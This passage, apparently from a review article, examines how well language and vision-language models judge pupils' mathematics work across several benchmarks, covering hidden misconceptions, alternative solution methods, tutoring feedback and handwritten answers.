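Two question types account for 71% of the hidden misconceptions because their numbers allow a wrong method to produce the right answer. On most questions, a misconception produces a wrong answer, which an answer key catches. The pupils who answered these two types weren't necessarily more confused than the others.

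Barton (2018), in *On Formative Assessment in Math*, gives five rules for a good diagnostic question, the last of which is that a pupil shouldn't be able to answer correctly while still holding a key misconception. He has written about 3,000 such questions and finds this rule the hardest to follow. One of his examples asks which of 20, 62, 24 and 26 is a multiple of 6. Pupils who confuse multiples with factors still choose 24, because none of the options is a factor of 6. His better version asks for a factor of 27 and includes 54, a multiple, among the options.

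The fault is easy to miss. Earlier in the same article, Barton describes asking a class for −5 − (−2) and getting the right answer, −3, from a strong pupil. He argues that one pupil's answer is little evidence of what the rest of the class understands. But the false subtraction rule also gives −3, so the answer alone would have been little evidence of her own understanding either. She showed that she understood by also giving a sound explanation.

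### What the models caught

In their first paper, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela compared T5, a small model trained on the labelled responses, with larger language models working from a prompt. T5 caught 57% of the hidden misconceptions. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, caught 84% and accepted 94% of the sound reasoning. Llama models caught about as many as Gemini but accepted only 55% to 68% of the sound reasoning, so they would have wrongly marked between about a third and nearly half of the pupils who had understood the question as having misunderstood it. Balanced accuracy was about 0.89 for Gemini and 0.70 to 0.76 for the Llama models.

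Balanced accuracy was slightly lower with a larger thinking budget, which lets a model write more reasoning before it answers. The difference may be noise, because with 61 cases, a single extra miss lowers the catch rate by 1.6 points and balanced accuracy by 0.8.

The catch rates are uncertain for the same reason. Gemini caught 51 of the 61 cases (84%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 91%. The small trained model caught 35 (57%), with an interval of about 45% to 69%. These intervals don't overlap, so Gemini's lead over the small model is probably real, but differences of a few points between the large models could be due to chance.

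### Four false alarms per detection, or fewer

Imran and Bulathwela's first paper gives about 4.3 false alarms for every real detection, even for Gemini. The ratio is high because hidden misconceptions are rare. Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of sound reasoning, and the test set has roughly 60 other responses for every hidden misconception. The first column of figures below applies the 6% to all of those responses, and the second applies it only to pupils who had the right answer and sound reasoning.

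| | All other responses | Right answer and sound reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misconceptions | 61 | 61 |
| Caught, at 84% | 51 | 51 |
| Responses open to a false alarm | 3,641 | 2,221 |
| False alarms, at 6% | 218 | 133 |
| False alarms per real detection | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The second column is more useful to a teacher because the first adds 1,420 responses with wrong answers, which a teacher can find with the answer key alone. According to the labels, those pupils also have a misconception, so flagging them isn't a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

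Suppose a class of 30 answers ten questions like these. About five of the 300 responses would hide a misconception, and Gemini would catch four of them. It would also flag about 11 responses with correct reasoning, so a teacher who followed up all 15 flags would find a misconception in roughly one in four. Using the paper's figure instead, there would be about 18 false alarms, and one flag in five or six would be real. A teacher could get through either list, but might stop reading it after being wrong about several pupils in a row.

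These averages combine very different questions. If all 15 questions had equal numbers of responses and similar shares of right answers, about 9% of responses to the two faulty questions would hide a misconception, compared with about 0.5% for the rest. At the same error rates, Gemini would raise one false alarm for every two real detections on the two faulty questions, and about eight false alarms for every real detection on the others. So it may make sense to check explanations only on questions where a known false method leads to the right answer.

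### A stricter rubric

In their follow-up, Imran and Bulathwela gave the models more choices than "misconception" or "no misconception". The new rubric builds on the way exam boards often award one mark for the answer and another for the method. It separates right answers with clear reasoning from those with visibly flawed reasoning, and labels a right answer "needs clarification" if the explanation is too short to judge. The models also received a mark scheme describing the expected method.

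| Model | Hidden misconceptions caught | Sent for clarification | Sound reasoning accepted | Sound reasoning flagged as a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the data | 57.4% | – | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 18.0% | 74.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.6% | 11.5% | 62.4% | 18.0% |

Gemma 4, an open Google model that can run on consumer hardware, flagged or queried 95% of the hidden misconceptions, but it did the same to more than a third of the pupils whose reasoning was sound. Imran and Bulathwela put its false alarms at roughly 8 per detection. That figure is consistent with counting only pupils who answered correctly, so the comparable figure is Gemini's 2.6 from the first paper, not 4.3.

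Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a classifier working alone isn't viable "at any foreseeable accuracy", but their own results for BERT, an older and much smaller model, suggest otherwise. BERT's 0.7% false alarm rate on 2,221 sound responses is about 16 false alarms, against 35 real detections, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. Although BERT misses the most cases, it may be the most useful model for a teacher who wants a short list worth acting on. However, it was trained on responses to these same 15 questions, and nobody has shown that it would do as well on new ones.

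Without the mark scheme, Gemma 4 caught just as many hidden misconceptions, but its false alarm rate on sound reasoning rose from 18.0% to 25.4%. Providing the expected method seems to help a model recognise sound reasoning more than it helps it detect misconceptions.

### Does the right answer mislead the model?

Imran and Bulathwela's explanation is that models take a right answer as proof of right reasoning. Training on these data would certainly favor this shortcut, since a program that read only the chosen option would be correct on 98.4% of the responses.

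The direct evidence comes from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's verdict. It gave most of the weight to the pupil's answer when BERT missed a hidden misconception, and to the explanation when BERT caught one. This is consistent with BERT using the answer as a shortcut, but the finding is exploratory because it rests on a few dozen cases and the estimates show association with a verdict, not proof of what caused it. A firmer test would keep the explanation fixed, change or hide the chosen answer, and see whether the verdict changed.

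Imran and Bulathwela also tried several standard remedies on the trained model, such as giving the rare class more weight and adding varied copies of its examples. None moved the catch rate outside the baseline's confidence interval, but that interval is 25 points wide, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

The shortcut explains much less about the large models. A model that trusted right answers too much would accept hidden misconceptions, but Gemma 4 rarely did so outright. Most of its mistakes were doubts about pupils who had both the right answer and a sound method.

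Some larger models do rely on the answer in other settings. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check college-level solutions that models had written. A solution can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, for example by using the formula for the circumference, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. The result, 4π, is right because 2πr and πr² are equal when r is 2. When eight models judged such solutions with access to the reference answer, they recognised between 5% and 46% of the flawed derivations.

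Those scores probably exaggerate the weakness. The four models that scored below 12% were specialised verifiers, which are developed mainly to compare final answers. Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which the verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight models, varied over eight attempts, so its score near half is partly a result of the selection. Their prompt also told the models to presume that a derivation was correct unless they found a fundamental error. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning judged 92% of final answers correctly and 88% of whole solutions, a much smaller gap.

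The shortcut would also have lowered a model's score only slightly in a competition to label the Eedi explanations. More than 1,850 teams entered, and according to The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025), the best scored above 0.948 out of 1. Each model could make three ranked guesses, earning full credit if the first was right and half if the second was. A model that always guessed "correct" first for a right answer, and named the misconception second, would lose about 0.008 if hidden misconceptions made up 1.6% of the responses, compared with a gap of 0.007 between the winner and the thousandth-placed team.

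### Better questions and second questions

The simplest remedy is to change the questions, which requires no model. Asking for (−5) − (−8) instead of (−8) − (−5) makes the false rule give a wrong answer, which any answer key can catch. Fixing the two faulty question types this way could have exposed about 43 of the 61 hidden misconceptions, whereas replacing the trained model with Gemini increased the number detected by 16. The 71% figure comes from only 15 questions on one platform, and other question sets may spread the problem more evenly.

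When a question can't be changed, a second question can help distinguish pupils who understand the method from those who reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Barton does this with whole classes by having pupils vote with their fingers, explain their choices, vote again and then answer a new question on the same skill. Imran and Bulathwela propose having the model write the second question for each pupil whose reasoning it flags as doubtful. The question either changes the numbers so that the suspected rule gives a wrong answer or asks about the step the pupil left out. They argue that flagging a pupil by mistake then does little harm, since explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway.

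A follow-up question can also fail to reveal wrong reasoning. A pupil who got (−8) − (−5) right by the false rule will also get (−9) − (−2) right. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give a similar case with powers. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have worked out −(2²), or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Asking for (−2)³ next would not separate the correct method from the first mistake, because both give −8. Asking for (−3)² separates all three, because the correct method gives 9, the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6. Xu and Yu propose having a program work out the answer each suspected rule would give and keep only questions on which the answers differ.

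They also prove that if a model reasons only from the question and the pupil's answer, more reasoning adds no information about which rule the pupil used. A written explanation adds some, but 16 words may not be enough to identify the rule, and then only a new response from the pupil can. Xu and Yu haven't tested their method on pupils. Imran and Bulathwela generated second questions for seven of the hidden misconceptions, but no pupil has answered them yet.

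## Valid steps that differ from the expected solution

Most problems have several good solutions, so when a pupil's step isn't in the mark scheme, a marker must decide whether it is a mistake or a different method. To test whether models can do this, researchers need unusual work that they know to be correct. Intelligent tutoring systems are a good source of such work, because their designers faced the same problem decades ago.

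### Listing every valid path

Designers who use the Cognitive Tutor Authoring Tools (CTAT), a long-established kit for building intelligent tutoring systems, set out the acceptable steps of an exercise as a graph. Each point is a possible state of the unfinished exercise, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The program accepts any action with an arrow leading out of the student's current state, and in some CTAT tutors there are dozens of these. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) put the work of building this at up to 200 to 300 hours for each hour of teaching, which explains much of the interest in having a language model do the checking.

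The graph is also useful for testing a language model because a researcher can look up a step that differs from the expected solution. With only one reference solution, someone has to judge whether that step is also correct.

Propositional logic suits this approach especially well. It deals with whole statements joined by "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). A student receives some premises and a goal, and reaches the goal by applying named rules one at a time. A computer can apply every rule to every statement, add the results and repeat, which produces a map of the possible proofs. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, did this with 15 rules for 32 problems from a logic tutor at a large American university. One of their proofs starts from these premises, and the goal is N:

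1. (¬K ∨ L) → (M ∧ N)
2. K → O
3. ¬O

The shortest proof has four steps. K implies O and O is false (premises 2 and 3), so ¬K follows by modus tollens. The student can then write ¬K ∨ L, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. This is the left side of premise 1, so M ∧ N follows, and then N.

Another student might begin by rewriting premise 2 as its contrapositive, ¬O → ¬K. This step is equally valid, and together with ¬O it gives ¬K. But the student still needs four more steps after rewriting the premise, so the whole proof takes five.

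Yasir and colleagues label each step by whether the rules allow it and whether it reduces the minimum number of steps left to the goal. A step is optimal if a rule allows it and the number falls by one, as with ¬K. It is a valid alternative if a rule allows it but the number doesn't fall, as with ¬O → ¬K. It is incorrect if no rule produces it from what the student has, such as writing M ∧ N straight away. A step is also incorrect if the student cites the wrong rule or the wrong earlier statements, so ¬K can be marked incorrect too. "Valid alternative" is therefore narrower here than elsewhere. It covers only detours, since the steps of a different proof that is just as short count as optimal.

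These labels are more exact than a teacher's judgment can be, but they may still mark some valid steps as incorrect. One rule lets a student attach any statement with an "or", and another lets them add pairs of "not" forever, so the graph must have a limit, and a valid step beyond it would count as incorrect. A valid step that repeats an earlier statement may also be labeled incorrect. In one printed example, Yasir and colleagues list as an error a student's use of modus tollens on (S → Y) → D and ¬D. The rule applies and gives ¬(S → Y), which the proof already contained. Unless the student went wrong later in the reasoning, the step was redundant rather than false.

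### Seven models mark their own steps

The benchmark starts from 516 different half-finished proofs that students had reached in a discrete mathematics course in spring 2023. The tutor's logs show what students entered but not why, so Yasir and colleagues used simulated students. Each of seven models wrote what it thought was the best next step for every proof, with its reasoning. The model then gave feedback on the step and labelled it as optimal, a valid alternative or incorrect. It did this in three roles, each with different information:

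- The "peer" saw the optimal next step.
- The "teacher" also saw the rule and the earlier statements that produce it.
- The "judge" saw what the teacher saw, plus the peer's feedback.

That makes 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 pairs of a step and its feedback. All the models had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99 on optimal steps. These were the easy cases because the prompt included the optimal step, so the models mostly just had to match the student's step to it.

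For the other steps, Yasir and colleagues report an over-rejection rate, the share of valid alternatives that a model labeled incorrect, and an over-validation rate, the share of incorrect steps that it labeled valid. The last column of the table shows the balanced accuracy calculated from these two rates, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Balanced accuracy |
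|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 28% | 59% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 66% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models as a group over-rejected valid reasoning and over-validated mistakes, but individual models failed in opposite directions. Llama rejected 91% of the valid alternatives and 94% of the incorrect steps, so it was rejecting nearly everything that differed from the expert's step. Gemini accepted 87% of the valid alternatives, but also 71% of the incorrect steps.

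Llama and Gemini are about equally poor at telling valid alternative steps from errors, and differ mainly in whether they tend to reject or accept unclear steps. Instructing them to be more generous would probably help students assessed by Llama but make Gemini's assessments worse. GPT-4.1 and o3 made fewer mistakes overall, but still rejected about four in ten valid alternatives.

One of the printed mistakes is an example of over-validation. A student claimed that B → ¬N is the contrapositive of ¬B → ¬N. The contrapositive is actually N → B, but the model in the teacher's role began its reply "Great job recognizing" and repeated the claim. B → ¬N does follow from other lines of that proof, though only after several steps. The model may therefore have accepted the claim because the statement was true, even though the student's reason for it was false, much like a right answer reached by a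 wrong method.

### What the comparison can't separate

The table allows only a limited comparison between models. The total of 10,836 pairs implies that each model judged only its own 516 steps, so the models judged different work. A model may also be inclined to approve a step it has just proposed as the best one available, which would raise the share of incorrect steps accepted. It might find real students' mistakes easier to detect. Llama's 91% is also a rough figure because it is based on fewer than 50 valid alternatives.

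Giving the models the expert's step may have caused some of the rejections. Yasir and colleagues found that the choice of model explained more than 95% of the variation in scores and the choice of role less than 1%. They conclude that the failures come from the models, not from a lack of information. But all three roles included the expert's step, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done without it. According to the human ratings, feedback from the teacher and judge roles often steered students who had taken a valid alternative back towards the expert's step, which may be a sign that the step influenced the models.

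All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones very likely do better. In the truss tests, Gemini 4 Argon rarely rejected correct work, though the correct examples were standard worked solutions, not detours. The preprint also leaves the typical distances to the goal blank, and its counts of proof states by difficulty level add up to 487 instead of 516.

### A second model to check the first

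*When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having a second model check the first one's feedback would help. It used the same 516 proofs, seven models and roles, but called the peer the tutor. This time the simulated student could revise its step after the feedback, and the researchers counted how often it ended on the optimal step.

| Model | Before feedback | After tutor | After teacher | After judge |
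|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 43% | 61% | 75% |
| Mistral Large | 24% | 38% | 42% | 56% |
| o3 | 25% | 48% | 61% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53% | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 77% | 84% | 80% |

Yasir and colleagues conclude that checking helps when the first feedback is unreliable but lowers performance by about 4 to 6 points when it is already good. They measured reliability by how often the tutor could name the right rule when given only the right step. GPT-4.1 did this 58% of the time, and Gemini and DeepSeek about 85%. Weaker tutors tended to repeat the student's wrong rule, which the judge could often correct.

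The gains for the weaker models are large, but the evidence for the loss is less convincing. It comes from comparing the judge's feedback with the teacher's, which the judge never saw. Compared with the tutor's feedback, which the judge was revising, DeepSeek gained 3 points and Gemini lost 1. A fairer test had the judge check the teacher's feedback. Only DeepSeek improved, by 4 points, although it was one of the two models whose feedback supposedly didn't need checking. The other models stayed the same or got worse.

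The scoring is a bigger problem for valid alternatives. Only the optimal step counts as success, so a student who offers ¬O → ¬K is scored as failing, and one who replaces it with ¬K is scored as improving. A tutor that pushed every student onto the expert's route would score best. Telling students the answer also raises the score, and the human raters found that the teacher role often did this.

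### Checking steps without an expert's answer

TutorGym tests whether a model can judge a step without seeing the right one, which the logic benchmark leaves out. Weitekamp and colleagues connected language models to 223 sets of exercises from three families of tutoring systems that had already been used in classroom studies. They wanted to know whether a developer could prompt a model instead of programming a checker. The model received the state of the exercise and a proposed action, and said whether the action was correct.

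The table gives the percentage of right actions that each model accepted and of wrong actions that it caught.

| Model | CTAT, right | CTAT, wrong | Apprentice Tutors, right | Apprentice Tutors, wrong | OATutor, right | OATutor, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.9 | 36.2 | 86.5 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 38.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.1 | 25.1 | 88.4 | 22.3 | 92.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 42.6 | 74.6 | 49.8 | 71.2 | 38.7 |
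| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 60.0 | 30.8 | 82.0 | 48.9 | 90.9 | 17.2 |

No model caught as many as half of the wrong actions in any family, so none did better than chance at spotting them. On the Apprentice Tutors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far too lenient, but it could still tell right actions from wrong ones to some degree, accepting 87% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones.

On the CTAT tutors, GPT-4o accepted 28% of right actions and 57% of wrong ones, so reversing its answers would have improved its results. These tutors allow the most freedom, with steps in any order and sometimes dozens of acceptable next actions. A model that treated one particular box as the only correct next step might reject the others. On the Apprentice Tutors, where each exercise runs in a fixed order, GPT-4o accepted 75% of right actions.

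The unfamiliar format is an equally plausible cause. The models saw each exercise as a structured text description of a web page, in which a correct number in the wrong box counts as a wrong action. They were also weak at the exercises themselves, producing an acceptable next action only 36% to 71% of the time. The wrong actions aren't typical of a class either, because Weitekamp and colleagues had no public student data for CTAT or OATutor and used DeepSeek-V2.5 to invent them.

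### The pull of the reference solution

Word problems make it easier to see whether a reference solution draws models towards one method. *Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a merchant choosing between $5,000 of jewelry, expected to rise by 2.5%, and $8,000 of electronic gadgets, expected to rise by 1.2%. The usual solution is to calculate both profits, $125 and $96, and choose the jewelry. Another is to calculate how much the gadgets would have to rise to match the jewelry's $125 profit. That is 1.56%, more than the expected 1.2%, so the jewelry is better.

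GPT-4o accepted the usual solution but marked the first two steps of the other one as calculation errors, although the arithmetic is correct and the prompt included an instruction to accept any reasonable solution.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues took 200 problems from GSM8K and wrote each standard solution as a single arithmetic expression. GPT-4o rearranged the expression without changing its value, then explained the new version in steps. A graduate student in education picked the best of three attempts for each problem. The researchers then made four wrong versions of each conventional and alternative solution, one each with a miscalculation, a wrongly copied number, a missing step and an invented fact. A model scored only if it identified both the position and the type of the error.

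The next table gives the percentage of solutions that the larger models diagnosed correctly. A matching reference is a correct solution that uses the same method as the student.

| Model | Conventional, no reference | Alternative, no reference | Conventional, conventional reference | Alternative, conventional reference | Alternative, matching reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 43.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 | 73.8 |
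| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2 | 55.6 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.3 | 37.2 | 77.5 | 48.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.3 | 38.8 | 59.3 | 43.5 | 60.8 |

Without a reference, the models scored 7 to 10 points lower on alternative solutions than on conventional ones. With the conventional solution as a reference, the gap grew to between 16 and 29 points, which Li and colleagues describe as amplifying the bias. Scores on alternative solutions also rose, by 5 to 12 points, but scores on conventional solutions rose more. When the reference matched the student's method, the gap nearly closed. This is consistent with Srivatsa and colleagues' finding that models locate errors better when given a correct version that keeps the student's layout.

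We can't tell from these scores whether a reference makes false alarms more common, because four-fifths of the solutions contain an error. With a reference, a model could catch more of those errors but also reject more of the valid alternatives, and its overall score would still go up. The matching reference is also unrealistically helpful, because the researchers made the wrong solutions by introducing errors into correct ones, and the matching reference is the original text.

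Li and colleagues also looked for the cause by measuring how probable each solution was according to open models, averaged over its words. Alternative solutions were less probable, and models were worse at diagnosing less probable solutions. This fits the idea that models are better at checking what they would have written themselves, but it is only a correlation, and for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini it relies on the open models' probabilities as a stand-in.

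### Making a reference that fits the student

The remedy is for the model to write its own reference solution, structured like the student's. Suppose candidate A gets 20% of 100 votes, B gets 50% more than A, and C gets the rest. One student counts votes, giving A 20 and B 30, which leaves 50 for C. Another uses fractions, so B has 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 of the votes, A and B together have 0.5, and C has the other 0.5, or 50 votes.

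The model first separates the facts of the problem from what the problem asks. It then turns each of the student's steps into a question, such as what fraction of the votes B received, and answers those questions from the facts. Finally, it marks the student's solution using its own answers as the reference. The reference follows the student's plan because the questions come from the student's steps.

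The new procedure raised the larger models' scores on alternative solutions by between 4 points (Qwen) and 20 points (Llama). The gap between scores on expected and alternative solutions fell from 9.6 to 3.8 points for Gemini, but only from 9.5 to 9.1 for GPT-4o. Adding an instruction to reason in writing before answering reduced the gap to between 2 and 5 points for all five larger models. With written reasoning alone, GPT-4o's gap was 4.1 points. For the smaller models, the procedure improved scores but often left the gap as wide as before.

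Turning steps into questions is probably weakest at catching errors in the student's plan. In the watermelon problem from StepVerify, the student mistakes the 18 leftover watermelons for the ones Carl sold. If the model turned that step into a question, it might ask how much Carl earned from the 18 he sold, and answering $54 would confirm the mistake. Li and colleagues' four error types don't include misunderstanding the question, the most common error in StepVerify, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

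There is also some evidence of this pull in real students' work. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini marked 30 students' answers to a proof question with five linked parts from an undergraduate computer science course. The model received the rubric and the instructor's solution. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of the solutions 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time. On the last part, the assistants agreed on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with either group on only 33%.

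Many of the model's lower marks were for real mistakes that it penalized more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking an approach very different from the instructor's. Mahinpei and colleagues don't count how often each happened, and they didn't run the model without the instructor's solution, so the study shows that a pull toward that solution exists in real marking but not how strong it is.

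### When the tutor prefers another method

A tutor can also accept a student's method as valid and still talk the student out of it. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) tested this on 150 interview-style programming problems. Each has three correct solutions: a brute-force one that tries every possibility, a faster one, and the fastest. The tutors were four open models, GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.8-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 12B.

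In one problem, a simulated student has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and suggests comparing each number with all the later ones. Llama's feedback was that this was a good start but would be slow on long lists, followed by a question about how the student might store the numbers already seen. The question hinted at the fastest solution, although the student's approach would have worked.

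The table gives the percentage of supportive replies, which Cen and Sonkar define as replies that help with the student's approach or give advice that would suit any approach. The tutor had begun some conversations with its own guidance and others by asking what the student was thinking. In half of the conversations, the student's approach was sound but the reason for it was faulty.

| Tutor | Sound reason, tutor guided first | Sound reason, tutor asked first | Faulty reason, tutor guided first | Faulty reason, tutor asked first |
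|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 34% | 53% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 46% | 41% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 51% | 42% | 42% |

When the student's reason was sound, asking first helped three of the four tutors, but the tutors still steered students elsewhere in 41% to 54% of conversations. The speed of the solutions doesn't fully explain this, because when the tutors opened by guiding students towards a particular solution, they chose brute force most often.

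Whether the steering does harm depends on the case. Many good teachers would mention the slow comparison in the example above. Drawing on research into classroom teaching, Cen and Sonkar argue that a tutor should let students finish their own method and then introduce a better one. The tutors often failed to do this too. Once the student had a working solution, Qwen seldom moved on to a faster one, and in about 6% to 7% of conversations the tutors pointed students towards a slower one.

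The simulated students followed a script and submitted their own solution whatever the tutor said, so the study can't measure how the advice affects a learner. GPT-OSS 120B also wrote the students' ideas and classified all the tutors' replies, including its own.

Cen and Sonkar then trained Gemma on about 640 invented conversations in which the tutor supports the student's method and suggests a faster one afterwards. On problems it hadn't seen in training, the share of supportive replies rose from 51% to 61% when the student's reason was sound and from 42% to 60% when it was faulty. Listing all three solutions in the prompt, in both training and use, made the trained model move on to a faster solution at the end of nearly every conversation, but made little difference to how often it supported the student's own solution.

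## Handwritten mathematics

In the tests so far, the models received typed text. Even the solutions that Hsu and colleagues' students wrote on paper were given to the models as typeset formulas. But a lot of school mathematics is handwritten, and some of it is drawings. Marking this work directly requires a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model has to read the page correctly before it can judge the work, because a misread digit can make a correct solution look wrong or hide a real error.

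### What pupils drew and what teachers asked

For *DrawEduMath*, Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025) collected 2,030 images of American pupils' answers to 188 problems, from grade 2 to high school. The pupils drew on screen or photographed their work on paper, then submitted it on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. The problems require drawings such as number lines, fraction strips and arrays of dots.

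Mathematics teachers described each image in enough detail for another teacher to redraw it without seeing it. They also wrote questions they would naturally ask about pupils' answers to each problem and answered them for each image, giving 11,661 question-answer pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o turned the teachers' descriptions into another 44,362 pairs. Two checkers judged 90 of 100 answers sampled from this larger set to be correct, so even a model that read every image perfectly would be marked wrong on some questions.

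Most of the questions are about what is on the page, such as how many triangles the pupil drew. Only 8.5% are about whether the work is right or what is wrong with it. Teachers care more about correctness than that share suggests, since 23% of the problem-specific questions they wrote are about it, compared with under 2% of those the models wrote.

One pupil drew a number line with 18/6 at the same point as 2. When asked which whole number corresponds to 18/6 on the number line, all four models in the 2025 study answered 3. That is the right value, but it isn't what the pupil drew, so a teacher who relied on the answer would miss the mistake. The models' answer is partly due to the question's wording, which doesn't mention the pupil, although the prompt told the models to answer from the pupil's response.

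### Wrong work is harder to describe

Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested 11 models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model was worse at answering questions about the content of images where teachers had reported an error than of images where they had not.

One possible reason is that difficult problems lead to more mistakes and to drawings that are harder to read. To rule this out, Lucy and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. The gap remained, ranging from 5.9 points for GPT-5 to 10.1 points for Llama 4 Scout.

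Pupils who make mistakes might also hand in messier pages, so Lucy redrew 336 of the images with a digital pen, one right and one wrong answer per problem, keeping everything where the pupil had put it. The models generally did better on the clean versions but still did worse on incorrect work than on correct work. The table gives the gap between correct and incorrect work in percentage points. The last column gives the share of the models' wrong answers about incorrect work that would have been true of most pupils' correct work.

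| Model | Gap within the same problem | Gap in the 336 originals | Gap after redrawing | Wrong answers that fit correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

Redrawing narrowed the gap for three of the four models, nearly halving it for Claude. Messy pages may explain some of the gap, but the sample is too small to say how much. Lucy also checked the teachers' descriptions when a drawing was ambiguous, so the redrawn versions were easier to interpret as well as neater. The remaining gap probably comes from the mathematics on the page.

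### Seeing the solution that should be there

Lucy and colleagues suggest that the models assume by default that a pupil's solution is correct. In one problem about mixing paint, pupils who answered correctly drew 9 squares for the cups of red paint. Another pupil drew 12, but a model reported 9. In another problem, the correct answer was an array of 12 dots. One pupil drew no array, but when asked how many dots it had, the model still gave a number.

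The second question contains a false assumption, and Lucy and colleagues noticed that models were especially likely to describe the correct solution in such cases. Such questions would be hard to avoid in a classroom tool, because teachers want to ask the same question about every pupil's page and some pupils won't have done what it assumes.

The 29% to 35% in the table is a rough measure of this tendency. Some of the matches could be coincidence. If a question has only two plausible answers, a model that answers incorrectly about a wrong drawing will often give the answer that is true of correct drawings, whatever caused its mistake. But the test can only find a match when most correct pupils share an answer, so it would also miss cases where correct pupils had drawn different things. About two-thirds of the wrong answers didn't match and need another explanation.

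The same tendency could also inflate the scores on correct work. A model that knows the paint problem needs 9 squares can answer correctly about every correct drawing without looking at it closely. So the gap may partly reflect lucky answers about correct work as well as poor reading of incorrect work. Showing the models the problem without the pupil's response would help separate the two.

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models that read the pages directly gave perfect handwritten solutions almost exactly the marks that human graders gave, and made larger errors on imperfect ones. The paper takes this as a sign that handwriting recognition isn't the limiting factor. But a model that filled in the expected solution would also do very well on perfect scripts, so those scripts are a poor test of reading.

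### Is the pupil right?

Questions about correctness were the hardest type for the 2025 models, as they had been for the older ones. Lucy and colleagues tested whether poor reading of the images was the cause by giving four models the teachers' descriptions along with the images. They left out 262 images whose descriptions gave away whether the work was right. Scores on correctness questions rose but stayed below the same models' scores on other questions without any description.

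Descriptions the models wrote themselves helped almost as much as the teachers'. This is surprising if descriptions help by correcting misreadings, since a model would repeat its misreadings in its own description. Some of the benefit may come from writing out what is on the page before judging it.

About half of the correctness questions ask for a yes-or-no judgment on one part of the work, such as whether the student put the decimal point in the right place. Another 45% are the same open question, asked about every image: "What errors does the student make in their response?" Lucy and colleagues separated the scores on both types by whether the student's work was correct.

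Some models did worse on correct work because they reported errors that weren't there, while others did worse on incorrect work because they missed errors or couldn't identify what was wrong. This pattern also changed between versions of the same model family, so a school that had checked one version for false alarms would need to check again after an update.

Some scores on the yes-or-no questions were close to 50%, which Lucy and colleagues compare with random guessing. But right and wrong work are scored separately. A model that accepts 90% of right work and catches 50% of errors misses half the errors, but it is guessing only if both scores are near 50%.

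When the student's work is correct, a model can answer the open question by saying that there is no error. When the work is wrong, the model has to describe the error in a way that matches the teacher's answer, so a low score can mean a poor description as well as a missed error. Like Srivatsa and colleagues' prompt, the question also implies that there is an error, so a model that finds fault with correct work may be doing so partly because of the wording.

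### FERMAT: errors copied out by hand

*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) uses injected errors instead, which makes the right verdict certain but doesn't preserve the mix of mistakes found in a real class. Its benchmark, FERMAT, has 2,244 handwritten solutions to 609 problems from grades 7 to 12. The researchers had GPT-4o alter correct solutions in set ways, checked the results, and paid 43 people to copy them out by hand and photograph them. The alterations include arithmetic slips, misused formulas, wrong symbols, and presentation errors such as wrong units.

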